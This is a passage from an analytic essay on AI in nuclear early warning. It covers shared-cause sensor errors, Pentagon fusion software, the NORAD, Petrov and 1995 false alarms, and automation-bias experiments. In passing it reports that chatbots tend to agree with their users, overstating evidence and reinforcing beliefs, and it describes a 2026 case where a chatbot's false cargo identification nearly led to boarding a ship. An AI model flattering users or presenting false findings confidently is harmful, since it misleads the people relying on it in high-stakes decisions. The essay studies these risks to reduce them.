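Suppose two sources each have a probability f = 0.001 of giving a false alarm in a given period. If their errors are independent, the probability that both give one is f² = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each source's errors come from a cause that affects both. The probability of a double false alarm becomes:

0.05f + (0.95f)² ≈ 0.00005

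That is about fifty times higher, or one in 20,000, and nearly all of the risk now comes from the shared cause. Even if only one error in a thousand had a shared cause, the risk would double. These numbers are illustrative.

If engineers improve each sensor enough to cut f tenfold, the risk from independent errors falls a hundredfold, but the risk from shared errors falls only tenfold. Adding a third sensor would not reduce the risk from a fault that affects all three.

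The calculation probably also understates the difference. Two false alarms can confirm each other only if they describe the same event, with matching times and places. Independent errors will rarely match, but a shared fault can easily produce two consistent reports. The simulated attack of 1979, for example, was coherent because someone had designed it that way.

AI could give satellite and radar errors a shared cause in several ways. In the simplest case, one model classifies both satellite and radar tracks, so a single flaw corrupts both. Two models from different companies are safer, but if both learned from the same simulated attacks, they may make the same mistake about an event the simulation left out. The risk also rises if the radar's classifier receives the satellite's conclusion as an input. It may then accept a weaker echo as a missile, so the radar's "confirmation" would partly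 repeat the satellite's report.

A shared data feed can do the same without AI. If both programs use the same catalog of known satellites, both may treat an object missing from it as new. Hayes warns that a bad sensor or wrong setting in equipment shared by theater and strategic warning could affect both.

AI could also help find faults. A program could learn how each sensor normally behaves and detect when one slowly becomes noisier, which a person watching thousands of readings might miss. It could flag a launch that one satellite reports but another, with a clear view of the same place, does not. It could also calculate when a radar should detect the missile and flag the launch report as doubtful if nothing appears. But the program can do this only if it receives the original sensor data by a separate route. If it had read only the fused picture in 1979, it would have found the false attack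 consistent. For a fault like the one in June 1980, comparing what went into a message with what came out is enough, and NORAD did that with ordinary software.

A fault-finding model could also make the dangerous mistake of treating an attack as a fault. An enemy might jam a radar or blind a satellite just before attacking, and a model trained on peacetime data would have learned that sensors disagree mostly because of faults. Hart and Goldwater similarly asked whether the officers who handled the false data so well could have dealt with a real attack that arrived behind it. It would be safer for the software to flag a suspect sensor than to remove its data.

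### The Pentagon's call for fusion software

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, was seeking AI software to combine scattered data on space and missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is a useful guide to what the military now wants from data fusion. DIU does not describe it as a nuclear command system, and Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported it as a missile defense project.

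The software must take in live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geographic data and classified intelligence reports. New data must be available to users within five seconds of arriving, and preferably within two. Each result must come with a confidence score, a visible line of reasoning and a record of the data it came from. The output must work for analysts who approve each step, for people who only supervise, and for fully automated workflows. DIU also wants direct links to other machines so that the results can drive automated command and control.

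Of these requirements, provenance would do most to prevent a shared mistake, because an officer could check whether two confirmations came from two sensors or from one report. A confidence score is less useful without it, because a model that counts the same evidence twice will produce a high score. The five-second limit would matter less in nuclear warning than in missile defense. Officers would still have to wait for the radars, and in both NORAD alarms they spent the minutes they had checking data already on their screens.

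DIU also wants the software to update its models of enemy weapons continuously, and considers automated retraining an advantage. Continuous updates would help in a war where new missiles keep appearing, but they would be hard to reconcile with Strategic Command's requirement for "strict control" of ITW/AA architecture and procedures. If a model is retrained on its own conclusions, an early misidentification can also become part of its baseline for what is normal.

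### Adding intelligence to the sensors

Satellite and radar data describe physical events, while intelligence reports mostly concern what an adversary intends and often depend on what the analysts were looking for. Combining them makes some sense because, as the Bayes calculation showed, an alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis than on a quiet day. But strategic expectations can then bias how the tactical evidence is interpreted. A plume that the software would score as doubtful in a calm week might be accepted as a missile because analysts have reported that an attack is likely.

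Officers could then count the same intelligence twice. In the crisis example, an alarm had a 27 percent chance of being real, after accounting for the heightened risk of attack. Suppose intelligence had raised that risk from one in a million to one in a thousand, and a machine included the intelligence in its score. An officer who mistook the score for pure sensor evidence and adjusted for the crisis again would put the chance above 99 percent. Designers can reduce this danger by showing the sensor score and the intelligence estimate separately.

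The Soviet Union provides a precedent for turning expectations into a number. In 1981 the KGB (the main Soviet intelligence service) and military intelligence began a program to find signs that the West was preparing a surprise strike. It was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad had to watch for signs such as lights on late in government buildings, blood drives and unusual movements by senior officials.

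The KGB also had a computer model that compared Soviet power with American power, according to a secret 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House on intelligence. The US government released the review in 2015. The model used some 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors to express Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its designers thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 percent and in critical danger below 40 percent. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45 percent. The KGB sent reports based on the model to the Soviet leadership every month.

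RYAN's influence is disputed. The historian Simon Miles has argued that it was still at an early stage in 1983, when fear of war was at its height. There is also no public evidence that the model's score fed into the Soviet satellite and radar system. RYAN was a strategic warning program, and its model measured the balance of power, which is poor evidence that an attack is coming on a particular day.

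Designers of fusion software can learn more from how officers collected the reports. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They sent alarming details anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow took the details as grounds for more concern. A program that treated each report as independent evidence would have steadily raised its estimate of the probability of an attack, even though Moscow's own request had prompted them all.

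## Judging the alarm under time pressure

Once sensor data reaches the command posts, officers have only minutes to decide whether to believe it. In the early 1980s, the United States made this decision through three conferences, each with more senior people than the last. The fullest open account is Marsh's (1985) Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*.

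### Three conferences

A duty officer at any of four command posts could call a missile display conference when the screens showed a possible threat. NORAD staff then telephoned the sensor site to ask whether its displays showed the same possible threat. They also checked the object against a catalog of more than 4,000 objects in space, looked at solar activity, and asked intelligence staff for relevant information, such as whether a missile test was due.

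If the site confirmed the threat, NORAD's commander called a threat assessment conference. This brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order precautions such as preparing bombers for takeoff. The commander reported "high" confidence only if two kinds of sensor agreed. The president joined at the last stage, the missile attack conference, which nobody had called as of 1985.

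Marsh obtained these counts from NORAD:

| Year | Routine missile conferences | Conferences to evaluate possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

In seven years, officers held 999 conferences on possible threats and only six threat assessment conferences. Marsh attributes the rise in conferences on possible threats to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so the rise does not necessarily mean that the danger grew.

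The counts show that officers routinely dismissed possible threats, but not how difficult each case was. A telephone call may have settled many of them. The habit of dismissing threats protects against a mistaken launch, though Marsh worried that people used to peace might also hesitate when an attack was real.

Marsh treats all six threat assessment conferences as false alarms in which the sensor site had no sign of a launch. This cannot be true of all six, because the radar at Mount Hebo reported a missile in October 1979 and the Soviet missile of March 1980 was real.

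Marsh then estimates how long the United States could expect to avoid an accidental nuclear war under two policies, both of which involve firing before enemy warheads land. If the president acted on one kind of sensor, the wait could be as short as a year, because there had been about one false alarm a year. If he waited for a second kind, two false alarms would have to overlap. For intercontinental missiles, Marsh requires the second alarm to start within 27 minutes of the first:

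P = 27 / (365 × 24 × 60) ≈ 0.000051

At one alarm a year, the expected wait for alarms from both kinds of sensor to overlap is about 19,500 years. Marsh calls this a worst case because it assumes the president fires whenever the alarms overlap. But the estimate also assumes peacetime and independent errors. If one alarm in a thousand had a cause that misled both kinds of sensor, the wait would fall to about 950 years.

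### The alarms of 1983 and 1995

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet satellite warning center south of Moscow. The computer reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. It rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

The Soviet satellites looked across the edge of the Earth so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. That night they picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds instead.

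Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews for treating the alarm as false. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Staff watching the satellite's pictures could not see a missile, and the ground radars had not confirmed one, although it was too early for them to do so. He also said he had been far from certain.

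Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors could have rejected the alarm, so the claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is too strong. But if he had reported an attack, the report would have reached Soviet leaders at a very tense time, and they would have had little opportunity to check it.

Petrov's reasoning about numbers would not always work. Marsh agrees that a mass launch is stronger evidence of an attack than a single missile, but notes that debris can make four or five missiles look like 30. The false attack on NORAD's screens in November 1979 was large enough to seem real by Petrov's reasoning, and a real attacker might begin with a few missiles aimed at command centers.

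On January 25, 1995, Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a Trident missile. Russian officers had to consider whether it was a single missile that could explode at high altitude and blind the radars before a larger attack. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal that connects the president to his commanders. Within minutes, officers could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Analysts disagree about how close Yeltsin came to a real decision. At the least, the officers responsible for dismissing false alarms did not stop this one, even though their government had the correct explanation.

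### A "new Petrov incident"

Boulanin and colleagues imagine a "new Petrov incident", in which a machine-learning system reports an attack that is not happening. They describe three human failures that could make the false alarm dangerous.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Petrov had good reason to doubt a new and unproven system, but an officer whose software had been right for ten years would have much less reason to doubt it. Trusting a reliable detector more than an unreliable one is reasonable, as the Bayes calculation showed. It becomes a bias when the officer skips a check that is still available, such as calling the sensor site.

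People can also trust a machine too little. Distrust helps when a report of an attack is false, as in 1983, but it does harm when the attack is real or when an officer overrules software that has correctly identified a reflection. A government that expects its officers to ignore real warnings may give them less discretion, which would remove the protection that Petrov provided.

The third failure is loss of situational awareness, in which the officer no longer understands what is happening. An officer who has spent years reading a program's conclusions may be unable to interpret the sensor data behind them, and so could distrust the program without being able to show that it was wrong. The officers of June 1980 could compare the displays because they knew what each should show.

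A common reply is to have a second AI system, with different algorithms and training data, check the first. This would catch many errors, provided the two systems do not make the same ones. But some states may lack the means or the will to build a second system, and a poorer nuclear power might have too little data to train even one good model. With two systems, an officer would still have to judge what to do when they disagree.

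Boulanin and colleagues doubt that AI alone would cause nuclear use. They think political tension, poor communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much. Petrov's case supports their view, since the five missiles on his screen would have been easier to dismiss in a calmer year.

### Experiments on trust in machines

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received advice, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers. The researchers also varied how well tested the adviser was said to be.

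People with the least experience with AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among people who knew the most. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make them worse at judging its advice.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether a chatbot's answers were right. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. The effect persisted under time pressure in a second experiment.

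Participants in the two groups were mostly members of the public working alone, with little at stake. Warning officers rehearse attacks, work in teams and follow procedures that require them to call the sensor site. These differences should make warning crews less prone to automation bias.

Other differences between the experiments and a warning center could increase automation bias. In the experiments, the machine was wrong often enough for people to notice, whereas a warning officer might see one serious error in a career, perhaps at the end of a dull night shift. The experiments are good reason to expect some automation bias in a warning center, but they cannot show how often it would lead an officer to accept a false warning of attack.

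Experience may not fully protect analysts either. Defense One (2026), a defense news site, quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from using the "gut feeling" that helps them identify rare exceptions. Petrov based his decision partly on that kind of intuition.

### What decision support could add

Decision support could help most with the checks that NORAD staff made by telephone. A program could search satellite catalogs, solar data and notices of planned launches at the same time, then summarize the results. In 1995 it might have found the Norwegian notice. In 1983 it could have calculated that the sun, the clouds and the satellite were in line.

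It could also list alternative explanations, with the evidence for and against each. This would be more useful than a single verdict because the officer could check it. Officers would still need access to the original data, since a summary can mislead by leaving out the one report that contradicts the others. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so an officer who asked for evidence of an attack might get an answer that overstates it. Defense One describes Princeton research in which this tendency gave people false confidence and reinforced what they already believed.

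The probability of a nuclear attack is hard to estimate reliably because there have been no nuclear missile attacks to test an estimate against. Engineers can check a claim that an object is "90 percent likely to be a missile" against thousands of past launches, but they cannot check "90 percent likely to be a nuclear attack" in the same way. A system could therefore report the first probability and leave the second judgment to people.

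Supporters of AI in early warning also hope faster analysis will give leaders more time to think. Marsh's timeline suggests the gain would be small. The computers needed about 30 seconds to evaluate a launch after detecting it, and the commander needed about another 30 seconds to assess it. The conferences might take a minute each. Waiting for a second kind of sensor took three to seven minutes, depending on the missile's path, which software cannot change.

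A minute would still matter in the hardest case, a submarine-launched missile with a 12-minute flight. Marsh estimates that the president would have two and a half minutes to decide at best and no time at worst. Leaders could gain far more time by not waiting for the radar, and a confident AI assessment two and a half minutes after launch would make that tempting. But acting without the radar would remove the best protection against a false alarm.

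The minutes saved by faster software might not go to deliberation, because commanders who know that the software is fast may expect an answer sooner. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams questions what human control means if AI speeds up events so much that people have to rely on it to keep up. Rules could protect time for deliberation, for example by requiring officers to record their own judgment before they see the software's assessment.

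### The Chinese ship

A 2026 case shows how a false AI output can get through a military organization. It was an intelligence error, not a missile warning, and involved no nuclear warning system.

According to an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

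According to the CNN passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that a special operations analyst had prepared it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

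The account rests on four anonymous sources. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that three senior Democrats had asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs.

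People caught the error only after the report had spread and forces had begun to move. Officials apparently had to investigate to learn that AI had helped write it, and officers assessing a missile attack would not have time for that. A similar report could affect nuclear warning indirectly by making officers more willing to believe a false alarm.

### What the rules cover

Most political pledges concern the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over that decision. A president who ordered a launch because of a false AI assessment would not have broken this pledge.

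Strategic Command's 2025 wording is broader. It calls for a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing" the president's decision as well as for carrying it out, language that also appears in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Attack assessment informs the decision, so the promise should cover it. But the promise does not define what the human has to do, so an officer who approved a classifier's result without looking at the sensor data might satisfy it.

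Congress took a narrower approach in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section lists the functioning of weapons, the validation of orders, and the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision. It does not mention missile warning or set a standard for testing warning software.

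Separating the warning system from launch authority is a more physical safeguard. Marsh notes that the computers that process warnings are completely separate from those that control launch procedures. A software error therefore cannot pass directly from a satellite classifier to a missile silo, but it could still lead to a launch if people believe the resulting warning and act on it.

Fail-safe reviews could have the widest scope. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, describes them as independent, periodic reviews meant to minimize the chance of accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear use. It wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct new reviews that account for AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but Williams argues that AI may undermine both assumptions.

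Such a review could examine details that the pledges leave out, such as who sets a classifier's threshold, whether officers can still see the raw data, and whether two apparently separate confirmations depend on the same training data. However, reviewers could not force a government to act on their findings, which would probably stay secret. They would also need to repeat the review whenever engineers retrained a model, because its behavior might have changed.
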